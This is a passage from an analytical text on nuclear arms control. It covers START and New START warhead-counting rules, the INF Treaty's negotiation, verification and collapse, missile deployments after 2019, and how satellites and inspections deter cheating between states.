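In 1985 Schelling complained that arms control had "gone off the tracks" since 1972. He wrote that negotiators argued over the number of weapons and neglected the features that make a first strike more feasible, such as accuracy and the number of warheads available for each target. The START treaties dealt with part of this complaint by limiting warheads directly, though their results depended heavily on the rules for counting them.

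| | START I | START II | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on deployed warheads | 6,000 | 3,500 | 1,550 |
| Warheads counted on a missile | A set number for its type | A set number for its type, with more freedom to lower it | The number it actually carries |
| Warheads counted on a bomber | One, or ten for an American bomber with long-range cruise missiles | As many as it can carry | One |
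| MIRVs on land-based missiles | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |

START I's bomber rule meant that an arsenal counted as 6,000 warheads could be much larger. In September 1991, Robert Reischauer, the director of the Congressional Budget Office, told the Senate that under the force his office expected, 267 American bombers could carry 5,578 warheads but would count as carrying only 1,122. With 4,877 warheads on missiles, the official total would be 5,999 and the real total 10,455. Reischauer said the treaty would only return both arsenals to their levels of 1982, when the negotiations began.

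The bomber rule makes more sense as a way to discourage a first strike. Reagan told his advisers in 1982 that bombers took 12 hours to arrive and were easier to spot than missiles, and he wanted to reduce the threat of a sudden attack. The treaty counted bombers lightly, which encouraged both sides to move warheads onto slower weapons. But the rule also favoured the United States, which had the larger bomber force.

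START I was stricter with ballistic missiles. It limited each side to 4,900 warheads on them and cut the Soviet Union's heavy ICBMs, the SS-18s, from 308 to 154. That would reduce the warheads on the SS-18s from 3,080 to 1,540. *The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and its verification* describes the purpose as reducing the deployments most capable of a first strike.

This cut made American silos safer only if the United States kept enough of them. In early 1991 it had 1,000 missiles in silos. At a kill probability of 0.8, an attack by all 308 SS-18s would have left about eight intact, while an attack by 154 would have left about 114. But 450 of the American missiles were old Minuteman IIs with one warhead each. If the United States retired those and kept the other 550, an attack by 154 SS-18s would also leave only about eight. Kent and colleagues had warned in 1988 that cutting numbers alone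 might not improve stability, and this would be an example.

The Soviet Union could also aim its other MIRVed missiles at any silos the SS-18s missed. START I therefore somewhat reduced the gain from a first strike, but left both sides with far more warheads than they needed to attack each other's silos. Submarines remained the main reason such an attack would be pointless.

### START II's ban on land-based MIRVs

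START II would have gone much further, limiting every land-based missile to one warhead and eliminating heavy ICBMs (O'Hanlon, Bryton and Hall, 1993, *Implementing START II*). The United States planned to keep 500 Minuteman IIIs with one warhead each. If Russia had attacked them with its own single-warhead missiles, it would have used more missiles than it destroyed, firing 500 to destroy 400 or 1,000 to destroy 480.

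The treaty set detailed rules to make the ban hard to reverse. Russia could reuse 90 of its SS-18 silos for smaller missiles, but only after pouring five metres of concrete into each and fitting a steel ring at the top to keep out large missiles. It had to destroy the rest. Bombers would count as carrying as many warheads as they could hold, so that the official total would match the real one.

As written, START II had two weaknesses. It allowed each side up to 1,750 warheads on submarine missiles, which could still be MIRVed, and the newest American one, the Trident II, was accurate enough to threaten silos. A state could also keep the warheads it removed. The United States planned to carry four on each submarine missile, which had room for eight, and one on each Minuteman III, which had room for three. Fully loading 432 submarine missiles and 500 Minutemen would have added about 2,700 warheads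 to an arsenal of 3,500. Because such a breakout was possible, how fast a state could reload its missiles mattered as much as the ceiling.

Reischauer had described a still more stable arrangement in 1991. Each side would have 1,000 strategic warheads, one per missile, on submarines, bombers and mobile launchers. His office expected about 600 American warheads to survive a Soviet first strike. Because the American forces would be so hard to destroy, even massive cheating that went unnoticed for months or years would not let the Soviet Union eliminate most of them. Such an agreement could work even with slow monitoring, since a country would gain so little by cheating.

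Many officials objected that such a small force could not hit enough targets to deter an attack. American war plans at the time apparently listed about 8,000 targets in the Soviet Union. Reischauer answered that 600 warheads could still destroy most major military bases, oil refineries and power stations. They disagreed about what deterrence requires. If 600 warheads are enough, a state can accept limits that make both sides safer from a first strike, but if it needs to hit 8,000 targets, including the other side's nuclear forces, it will want to keep many of the weapons that such limits remove.

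START II had the strongest rules against a first strike of any of these treaties, but it never took effect, so neither side had to give up its land-based MIRVs.

### New START

New START capped deployed weapons and also limited each side to 800 missile launchers and bombers, deployed or not, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) explains. This restricted how many spare launchers a side could keep ready. The treaty counted the warheads each missile actually carried, so each warhead a side removed from a deployed missile lowered its total by one.

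New START did not revive the ban on land-based MIRVs, so a state's vulnerability to a first strike depended heavily on how it arranged the warheads it was allowed. Suppose a state puts 400 of its 1,550 warheads on land-based missiles. If it spreads them over 400 silos, an attacker has to use 800 warheads, more than half its own allowance, to destroy about 384 of the state's warheads. If the state instead puts ten on each of 40 missiles, which the treaty also allowed, the attacker can destroy the same number with only 80.

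Trachtenberg reports another complaint, that counting each bomber as one warhead would have let Russia exceed not only 1,550 warheads but also the 2,200 allowed by the Moscow Treaty. That is a fair criticism of the treaty as a limit on numbers, but it matters less for a surprise attack, because bombers are too slow for one. Critics also noted that Russia could build up to some of the limits while the United States had to reduce. By then, though, each side's incentive to strike first depended more on where it put its warheads than on a few hundred more or fewer in total.

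## A ban on a whole class of missiles: the INF Treaty

The SALT agreements on offensive weapons did not limit land-based missiles with ranges below 5,500 kilometres. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, whose 5,000-kilometre range was just below that threshold. It was mobile, its solid fuel made it quick to fire, and it carried three accurate warheads. The missiles it replaced, the SS-4 and SS-5, each carried one inaccurate warhead and took a long time to prepare for launch. An SS-20 deep inside the Soviet Union could reach most capitals in Western Europe, as well as China and Japan.

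American officials were not very worried, because their strategic weapons already deterred an attack on Europe. But the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, warned in a 1977 speech that the SS-20 was adding to a Soviet advantage in Europe just as SALT II was about to make the superpowers' strategic forces equal. NATO answered in December 1979 with a plan to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe while offering Moscow talks to limit such weapons. The plan called for 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, all in West Germany, and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, a land-based version of the Navy's Tomahawk.

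### Minutes to decide

The two American missiles differed greatly in speed. In the table, the flight times for ballistic missiles assume the path that needs the least energy, and the cruise missile flies at about the speed of an airliner. The last column assumes that a government needs eight minutes to detect a launch, assess the warning and carry out an order to fire.

| Missile | Distance | Flight time | Time left to decide |
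|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM | 10,000 km | 32 minutes | 24 minutes |
| SS-20 | 5,000 km | 21 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Pershing II | 1,800 km | 11 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Ground-launched cruise missile | 1,800 km | About 2 hours | Depends on when radar detects it |

A Pershing II's flight lasts about a third as long as an ICBM's but leaves only an eighth of the time to decide, because detection and launch take the same time for both. A leader with three minutes to decide could fire on the evidence of a single radar, or authorize commanders in advance to fire without orders. Both options raise the risk of starting a war by mistake. The leader could also wait and accept that the order to retaliate might never go out, which weakens deterrence.

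The 108 Pershing IIs could have destroyed at most about 8 percent of the Soviet Union's ICBM launchers, so they did not threaten the Soviet second strike as a whole, but they did threaten the leaders who would order it. *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012) reports that Soviet leaders may have believed the missile could reach Moscow and kill them in a quick surprise attack. The Soviet Union put the missile's range at 2,400 kilometres. The United States put it at 1,800 kilometres, which from West Germany reached about as far as the western edge of the Moscow area.

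Soviet conduct in the talks suggests that this fear was real. The Soviet delegation stayed in the negotiations when the first cruise missiles arrived in Britain in late 1983, but walked out when the first Pershing IIs reached West Germany. In 1986 Soviet officials indicated that they might accept some American cruise missiles in Europe, but no Pershing IIs.

### From the zero option to the treaty

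President Reagan proposed the "zero option" in November 1981. The United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-4s, SS-5s and SS-20s. Most analysts thought Moscow would never trade missiles it had for missiles NATO had only planned, and some of the proposal's supporters in Washington seem to have liked it for that reason.

The Soviet counter-proposal would have limited each side to 300 medium-range missiles and aircraft in Europe by 1990. It counted British and French weapons on the American side, which would have left no room for the new American missiles. In 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe, and the United States would give up the Pershing II. This would have allowed 300 American warheads, all on slow cruise missiles, and 225 Soviet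 warheads on SS-20s. The Pentagon opposed a deal that banned American ballistic missiles from Europe but not Soviet ones, and Moscow did not support it either.

Soviet leaders hoped that the huge anti-nuclear protests in Western Europe would stop the deployment, so they had little reason to pay for a treaty that would do the same. The protests failed to stop it. Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev took office, and over the next two and a half years he gave up the main Soviet demands:

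- In October 1985 he stopped asking for compensation for British and French weapons.
- At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986 he accepted zero in Europe, with each side keeping 100 warheads elsewhere.
- On 28 February 1987 his government offered to conclude this treaty separately from the talks on strategic weapons and missile defence, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts.
- In July 1987 he agreed to give up the missiles in Asia too.

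Moscow also proposed banning missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres, and West Germany agreed to scrap 72 older Pershings of its own. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987.

Bohlen and colleagues find it hard to believe that Moscow would have accepted these terms if NATO had not deployed its missiles. The deployment made a race (R) much worse for the Soviet Union than it had looked in 1981. But NATO had been deploying the missiles for almost two years before Moscow made its first large concession, and Gorbachev also wanted better relations with the West so he could reform the Soviet economy. The deployment gave him something to gain from a deal, though an older and more rigid leader might still have refused one.

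### Why zero is easier to check than a number

Suppose a treaty allows a country 100 mobile missiles, which it can keep at any of 200 sites, with no more than one at each. Inspectors who visit 20 sites at random will find ten missiles on average if the country has 100, and twelve if it has 120. But even if it has only 100, they will find twelve or more about a quarter of the time, so finding twelve would not prove that the country had cheated.

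Now suppose the treaty bans the missile altogether and the cheat hides 20 of them among the same 200 sites. Inspectors who visit 20 sites at random have an 89 percent chance of finding at least one missile, which is enough to prove a breach.

A ban also removes the lawful activity that could hide a breach. A state allowed to keep 100 missiles needs crews, spare parts, bases and occasional test flights, all of which could support another 20 kept in secret. Under the INF Treaty, neither side could produce or flight-test the banned missiles, so any test was a violation and a hidden stock would become less reliable each year. Japanese officials also objected to leaving some SS-20s in Asia because the missiles would still threaten Japan. The Soviet Union could also have moved them back to Europe quickly.

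A few dozen hidden SS-20s would have changed little, because both countries kept thousands of strategic warheads. A limit of zero would be riskier in a treaty that covered all nuclear weapons, because a cheater gains more when forces are small.

Parties to a ban can still argue about which weapons it covers. The Soviet Union long insisted that its SS-23 could not fly 500 kilometres, before agreeing to destroy it. The first stage of a permitted Soviet missile, the SS-25 ICBM, was also almost identical to that of the banned SS-20. The Soviet side disclosed this only in the last weeks of the talks, and Bohlen and colleagues think the treaty would have failed if the negotiators had not found a way to tell the two missiles apart.

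### What the inspectors did

Each side first gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases. Inspectors visited the listed sites to check the numbers, watched the other side destroy its missiles, and returned to confirm that the bases had closed. By June 1991 the United States had eliminated 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, a total of 2,692.

Each side could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year during the first three years, and both used all 60. The host had to get a team of up to ten inspectors to the site within nine hours, and the team could stay for up to 24 hours, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. The inspectors could visit only sites covered by the treaty. The US government had considered inspections "anywhere, any time", but did not want Soviet officers to have the same freedom in the United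 States.

The Soviet Union was turning some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and a sealed SS-25 canister might have hidden an SS-20. The permitted SS-25 had one warhead and the banned SS-20 had three, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured both types at Soviet bases to set a benchmark. Inspectors could then hold a detector outside a canister, and if the reading differed from the benchmark by more than 50 percent, the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened whatever the readings.

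In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) cite this check as an example of good verification because it relied on a physical measurement that experts could validate independently. They note that nothing comparable exists for AI systems.

New missiles posed a similar problem. A plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow, had assembled SS-20s and was still assembling SS-25s. From July 1988 the United States could keep up to 30 inspectors there around the clock for as long as 13 years. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that they could patrol the perimeter and check what came out of the gates, but not enter the plant. They weighed and measured any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile. The treaty also let them scan the missile inside to tell the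 two types apart, since the SS-25 had three stages rather than two and its second stage was 20 centimetres longer than the SS-20's. Eight times a year they could look inside a canister of their choice.

If the plant produced about 31 missiles a year, the rate at which the Soviet Union deployed SS-25s in the late 1980s, eight random openings would have had a 26 percent chance of catching a single disguised SS-20 and a 72 percent chance of catching at least one of four. The scanner also checked every railcar, so cheating at Votkinsk would have been risky.

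But the scanner arrived late. The Moscow Times (2015) reports that Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents used the delay as evidence that nobody could verify the treaty. The Special Verification Commission, the treaty's forum for disputes, also spent much of its first 18 months on portal monitoring.

The Soviet Union insisted on equal treatment, so up to 30 of its inspectors watched a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. Magna did not pose a comparable risk of banned missiles being disguised as permitted ones, but without Soviet access to Magna, the United States would have found it much harder to get access to Votkinsk.

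### What held the treaty up

Neither side's second-strike capability depended on these missiles. Bohlen and colleagues call the two strategic arsenals "insurance" and doubt that either government would have given up a whole class of weapons without that insurance. The Soviet Union could still deter Britain, France and China with the forces that deterred the United States. Both sides could also keep similar missiles on ships and aircraft, because the treaty covered only ground-launched missiles.

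Cheating (T) therefore brought little more than complying (C), so the treaty could survive slow detection as long as a cheater stood to lose from a race. In the earlier example, where T is 3.5 and C is 3, raising the value of a race (R) from 1 to 2.9 cuts the tolerable delay from 15 rounds to one, because even a small gain can tempt a government that expects to lose almost nothing afterwards.

Something like this seems to have happened to Russia. In 1987 an arms race meant facing Pershing IIs in West Germany. By the 2000s the Pershings were gone, and few American allies were likely to welcome replacements. Complying had also become less attractive. Russia's conventional forces were weaker than NATO's, and by 2012 nine other countries, including China, Iran, Pakistan and North Korea, had land-based ballistic missiles of the banned ranges. In 2007 the defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, called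 giving up medium-range ballistic missiles "the gravest mistake". President Putin proposed extending the ban to all countries. Washington endorsed the general idea, but Russia showed little sign of a sustained effort to persuade anyone else to join.

Bohlen and colleagues argued in 2012 that Russia did not need such missiles, since it had plenty of other weapons for the same targets and would alarm its neighbours by deploying more. The argument was reasonable, but the Russian government evidently weighed the benefits and drawbacks differently.

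### The 9M729 dispute

*How the INF Treaty died*, from the Arms Control Wonk archive, shows that arms control specialists were debating reports of a Russian breach by December 2013. In July 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of violating the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile that Russia calls the 9M729 and NATO calls the SSC-8.

Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, set out the accusation in November 2018. The treaty allowed either side to test cruise missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Coats said Russia had flown the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then less than 500 from a mobile one. Either kind of test could look lawful on its own, but the two together gave Russia a mobile missile of banned range.

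Russia denied this. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's canister and launcher and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. Observers could not verify that by looking at the canister, because a cruise missile's range depends largely on how much fuel it carries, and the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. The radar at Krasnoyarsk had been easier to judge because it was enormous, could not move and plainly faced the wrong way.

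Russia made accusations of its own, the most substantial about American missile defence sites in Romania and Poland, whose launchers were similar to those that fire Tomahawks from ships. The United States replied that the sites could fire only interceptors. The US Army's later Typhon system fires Tomahawks from a land-based variant of the ship launcher, so the Russian worry had some technical basis, but this does not show that the launchers in Romania and Poland could fire them.

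The commission could not resolve either complaint. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments should raise such concerns early and in private, because positions harden once a dispute becomes public.

President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. His national security adviser, John Bolton, confirmed the decision in Moscow a few days later (Pifer, *RIP INF*). In February 2019 the United States gave formal notice that it would withdraw unless Russia dismantled the missile (Anderson and Nelson, *The INF Treaty*). Russia kept the missile, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

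China was another reason for leaving, besides Russia's breach. It had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of land-based missiles, many with conventional warheads, while the treaty barred the United States from having any of the same range. In 2011, before any public accusation against Russia, Bolton co-wrote an article urging withdrawal unless the treaty could be extended to China, Iran and North Korea. Officials who thought this way would have preferred a lawful arms race to staying in the treaty even if Russia had complied fully.

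Later American deployments support this reading. The Army took its Typhon missile system to the Philippines in 2024 and to Australia in 2025. Still, the Russian breach gave the United States a reason for leaving the treaty that its European allies could accept, and the decision would have been much harder to defend without it.

### Missiles since 2019

After the withdrawal, Putin promised not to deploy the banned types of missile in any region until American ones arrived there. NATO governments rejected the offer because they believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) reports that Washington told its allies in 2019 that Russia had four battalions armed with the missile. In 2020, Putin suggested that each side inspect the other's disputed sites, including Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania.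 The United States was willing to discuss such measures but broke off the talks when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

In November 2024 Russia fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It carried 36 inert projectiles. Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, puts its probable range at about 3,500 kilometres and says it can carry up to six nuclear warheads.

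On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry said that Russia no longer considered itself bound by its moratorium, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia. The moratorium had restrained Russia very little, since it had already deployed the 9M729 and used the Oreshnik in war.

The Biden administration had intended to station Typhon in Germany temporarily, but by May 2026 the Trump administration had in effect shelved the plan (Höller, 2026, *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown*). *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?* (ntv, 2026) cites a report that the Pentagon feared provoking Russia. If that report is right, the prospect of a Russian response restrained Washington even without a treaty.

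It did not restrain Germany, whose chancellor, Friedrich Merz, announced in July that the country would buy Tomahawks and station them on its own soil. Defense News' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026) reports that the purchase also includes Typhon launchers. The first missile may not arrive until 2031, according to internal documents cited in Großwald's *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production* (2026). A revived treaty between the United States and Russia would not cover these missiles unless Germany joined it.

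Japan has hosted Typhon launchers on Kyushu. Their Tomahawk missiles can fly up to 1,600 kilometres, according to Xinhua's *Russia warns Japan over U.S. Typhon missile deployment* (2026). The Insider's *Russia demands removal of U.S. Typhon missile systems from Japan* (2026) reported that Russia demanded the launchers' removal and China protested, but that the launchers were due to go into storage at an American facility in Japan from mid-October.

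Russia has meanwhile moved towards basing the Oreshnik in Belarus. In December 2025 Lewis and two colleagues identified an old airfield near Krichev, five kilometres from the Russian border, as the likely site. In September 2026 Ukraine's intelligence chief said that units of a brigade equipped with the missile were in Belarus, according to Murdoch's *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat* (2026). Lenta.ru's *Размещение «Орешника» в Белоруссии* (2026) reported in November that the Belarusian foreign minister, Maxim Ryzhenkov, had called the deployment a forced response to the militarisation of the European Union.

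The Oreshnik has a range of 3,500 kilometres, so moving it five kilometres across the border into Belarus adds almost nothing to its reach, and the choice of Belarus looks mainly political. The missile's speed matters more than the move. An Oreshnik fired from Krichev could reach Berlin, about 1,200 kilometres away, in around nine minutes, while a Tomahawk would need nearly two hours to fly 1,600 kilometres.

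## Monitoring: satellites, inspectors and the fear of spying

The United States and Russia could not settle their dispute over the 9M729 missile by looking at its canister. If neither side can tell whether the other is keeping to a limit, a cheater has little to fear. Until the INF Treaty of 1987, Washington and Moscow dealt with this problem by setting limits mainly on things each could observe from outside the other's territory.

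### What each side could see for itself

The ABM Treaty was the first agreement to mention "national technical means", which Krepon's *National Blindness & National Technical Means* (2010) calls a polite way of saying spy satellites. Some of these satellites took photographs, and others detected heat or intercepted radio signals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*.

A silo under construction is hard to hide from satellites. A Minuteman silo is about 24 metres deep and 7.6 metres wide, and digging one leaves about 1,100 cubic metres of earth, according to *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025). Submarines and bombers are built in a few large plants whose locations are widely known. Governments are no longer the only ones using these methods. Over two months in 2021, private analysts used satellite images to reveal hundreds of new silos in northern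 China.

Missile tests revealed details of a missile's payload that photographs could not. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as its acceleration and fuel use back to its engineers. Anyone who intercepts these measurements, known as telemetry, can estimate the payload's weight, and radar can detect the missile releasing its warheads. SALT II depended on this kind of evidence because it counted MIRVs by how each type of missile had performed in tests.

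The SALT agreements banned deliberate concealment but did not require either side to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could go on doing so. SALT II also prohibited encrypting telemetry when that would impede verification. The Soviet Union continued to encrypt much of its telemetry, and the two governments disagreed about whether this broke the rule.

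SALT II also required visible differences between weapons that looked alike from above but counted differently under its limits. The United States, for example, added curved fairings to the wing roots of B-52s that carried long-range cruise missiles, so that Soviet satellites could identify them.

Coe and Vaynman argue that better satellites made the SALT agreements possible. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences, with inspectors to check. The Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors, and American officials privately doubted they could accept Soviet ones, who might learn about American warheads and the devices that helped those warheads get past defences. By the time of SALT I, satellites could reliably count launchers, so the negotiators limited launchers and did without inspectors.

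Satellites were probably only part of the explanation, because the United States had been photographing the Soviet Union from orbit since 1960. The Soviet Union also had good reason to refuse a freeze in 1964, regardless of how the two sides would monitor it, because it was far behind in missiles.

### What START I and New START added

START I combined satellite monitoring with access on the ground. It tracked each weapon from the time it entered the treaty's accounts until it was destroyed or converted, an approach Mayhew and colleagues call the lifecycle principle. The treaty's inspection rules alone filled 74 pages. New START kept the basic method but simplified it.

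| Method | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Data exchange | Numbers, types and locations, every six months | The same, with an identifying code for each missile and bomber |
| Notifications | Movements, conversions, eliminations and test launches | Similar |
| Telemetry | Recordings from nearly all test flights, with few exceptions to a ban on encryption | Recordings from up to five launches a year |
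| Missile plants | Permanent monitors at the gates | No permanent monitors |
| Inspections | Separate types for checking data, warheads, suspect sites, eliminations and closed bases | Ten a year at bases with deployed weapons, eight at sites with only non-deployed ones |

The methods worked much better together than separately. Suppose Russia's data listed ten missiles at a base, and a notification then reported that one had left for repair. An inspector who arrived the next week should find nine, with the right identifying codes. Russia would have to explain a tenth missile or a wrong code. The US State Department (2023) therefore described most notifications as useful mainly when combined with inspections.

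New START inspectors counted the warheads on only a small sample of missiles. At a Russian missile base, the American inspectors chose one deployed missile, and their hosts showed them its front section with the warheads under a cover. The inspectors counted the bumps and compared the total with the number Russia had declared. If Russia said one of the objects was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. The covers protected design secrets, but Russian inspectors complained that the hard covers on the American Trident II might hide more than eight warheads.

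During the Cold War, both governments would probably have rejected such a close look at their missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Deter and Downsize* attributes the change to three decades of practice with managed access, in which the host lets inspectors in but controls what they can see.

From February 2011 until the pandemic halted inspections in 2020, the United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START and exchanged 19,852 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. That is about six notifications a day. Both sides also used essentially all of their inspections. Each was allowed 18 a year, which makes 324 for the two sides over nine years, and they had carried out four more in 2020.

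In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification in 31 arms control agreements on a scale of 0 to 100. START I came first with 58.7, followed by New START with 56.8 and the INF Treaty with 53.7. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no agreed system of verification, scored 18.8. The researchers chose the weights themselves, and the scores measure how extensive the rules are, not how likely they are to catch a cheater.

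New START's monitoring system broke down before the treaty ended. The US State Department (2025) reported to Congress that Russia refused to allow inspections from 2022 and, after announcing in February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty, also withheld the required notifications and data. The United States responded by refusing inspections and withholding its own notifications, data and telemetry, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Both sides continued to announce ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

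### How much monitoring is enough?

Detection probability is the chance that monitoring will uncover a breach of a given size within a given time. Suppose a country has 500 missiles, and each year its rival can check the warheads on ten of them, chosen at random. The table shows what happens if the country secretly adds one warhead each to some of the 500 missiles.

| Missiles with an extra warhead | Chance of discovery within one year | Within three years |
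|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 26% |
| 50 | 65% | 96% |
| 250 | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

A cheater could lower its risk of discovery by putting the extra warheads on fewer missiles. Adding five to each of 50 missiles would also produce 250 extra warheads, with only a 65 percent chance of discovery in the first year. But the missiles would need room for them, and satellites might detect the modifications.

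The other side also has to discover a breach while it can still respond. Suppose it has four years to respond, and responding takes one year. Its inspectors then have three years to find the breach, and if 50 missiles have been altered, they have a 96 percent chance of finding it. If the other side has only two years to respond, its inspectors have one year and a 65 percent chance.

American officials called verification "effective" if it would reveal militarily significant cheating early enough for the United States to respond and deny the cheater its advantage, even if it did not expose every violation. The New START negotiators decided that 18 inspections a year would meet this standard, a number that Morić and Korda describe as neither sacred nor fixed.

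Under this standard, how closely a treaty needs monitoring depends on the forces it limits. A hundred secret warheads would add little to an attack on a thousand silos, so discovering them late would do little harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear programmes, has much less room for error. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) describes its task as the timely detection of any diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. That is roughly enough for one bomb, and one bomb would matter far more to a country that had none than to a country with a large arsenal.

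Americans who agreed on the standard for verification could still disagree about a treaty. Coe and Vaynman attribute many of the arguments in Washington over verification to different estimates of how likely the Soviets were to cheat and how much cheating would matter. They also ask why the two governments did not satisfy the sceptics by allowing more inspections.

### When inspection itself becomes a threat

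Their answer is the risk that inspectors will help an attacker. In their model, one state is tempted to arm and another monitors it. Under a "closed" deal, the monitor relies on its own satellites and spies. Under an "open" deal, the first state also helps, for example by admitting inspectors. Leaving out the discount for time, monitoring deters cheating if

[s + (1 − s)τ] × V ≥ sG − k

Here s is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and success would make the attempt obvious. τ is the chance that the monitor detects the attempt. V is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, and the monitor could offer all of it as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the cheater would be after succeeding than after being caught, and k is the cost of trying.

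If V is 2, G is 6, and k and s are both 0.2, the monitor must detect at least 37.5 percent of attempts. If s rises to 0.3, the minimum rises to 71 percent. A weapon that a state can acquire more quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

There is also an upper limit on how much monitoring a deal can include. The more the monitoring state learns, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and at some point it would rather exploit what it knows than keep the agreement. The arming state will not allow that much monitoring. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the arming state can safely allow, no deal is possible.

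In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspectors could learn whether the host was complying and nothing else, even for a weapon that would greatly shift the balance of power. With perfect monitoring, the other side would detect a breach at once and would be no worse off than if it had never made a deal. This again assumes that little arming can happen in any one period.

Inspections might expose more or fewer secrets depending on where the banned work takes place. Reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, so inspectors can check a ban on producing nuclear explosive material without seeing much else. A ban on turning that material into bombs is harder to check, because the work can be done quickly at many military bases and can look like tests of ordinary explosives. Inspectors would have to visit bases full of unrelated secrets.

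### Evidence from Iraq, the interwar navies and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Coe and Vaynman report that it had suspended its programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his Special Security Office. That agency had hidden the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam. The CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

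Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would have accepted full inspection, and avoided the war, if inspections had not endangered the regime. The claim about avoiding the war is less convincing. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, and they entered some of the palaces, but the invasion went ahead four months later. An American government that wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons might not have accepted any level of proof.

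The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 limited large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could hardly miss a battleship that took years to build in an open yard. The British Admiralty considered inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships.

The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. A country could quickly call up trained reservists or convert an airliner factory, so a limit would have required inspectors. Intrusive supervision of Germany after the First World War had shown that inspection could work. But Britain feared that inspectors would reveal how low its military stocks were. France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it. The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

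Both superpowers recognised early in the Cold War that inspections could expose military secrets. The CIA observed in a 1951 estimate that more thorough inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but disclose more American secrets. In 1963 American analysts judged that Moscow objected to inspectors mainly because access to Soviet territory could help the United States find targets for a counterforce strike. That year the two sides banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests after failing to agree on inspections.

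By 1987 the two governments had found inspections they could both tolerate, including monitors who stayed outside a missile plant's gates. Soviet leaders had also reconsidered how dangerous inspections were. Coe and Vaynman cite a 1986 meeting at which the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, discussed inspections of conventional forces in Europe. Marshal Akhromeyev warned that inspectors would see "all that shame", meaning the poor state of Soviet divisions. The political leaders overruled him, apparently because they thought inspections would embarrass the armed forces more than endanger the country.

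This evidence shows that fear of spying blocked or shaped several agreements, but not that it was always the main obstacle. The United States made some offers of inspection insincerely, expecting Moscow to refuse and look worse for it. The failure to limit MIRVs in 1972 was due in large part to American officials who wanted to keep their country's lead.

### Why secure forces help

A secure retaliatory force reduces how much a rival needs to see, because small breaches gain little. It can also let a state safely show more. Suppose a country keeps single-warhead missiles at some of many possible sites, and its rival can attack only the missiles that inspectors have found. The rival fires two warheads at each of those missiles, each with a 0.8 probability of destroying its target. In the table, the country needs 20 surviving warheads to deter an attack.

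| Retaliatory force | Largest share of sites it can safely open |
|---|---|
| 40 missiles | 52% |
| 100 missiles | 83% |
| 400 missiles | 99% |
| 40 missiles, plus 20 warheads on submarines at sea | 100% |

If inspectors had to visit 60 percent of the sites to deter cheating, the country with 40 missiles could not accept a deal, but the other three countries could. The example assumes that missiles stay where the inspectors found them and that 20 warheads are enough to deter an attack.

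The superpowers' forces had a further advantage because much of what inspectors saw was no longer secret. Satellites had already located the silos, so an inspector who counted the warheads on a missile learned little that would help destroy it. Inspectors who visited submarines in port learned nothing about where the submarines would patrol.

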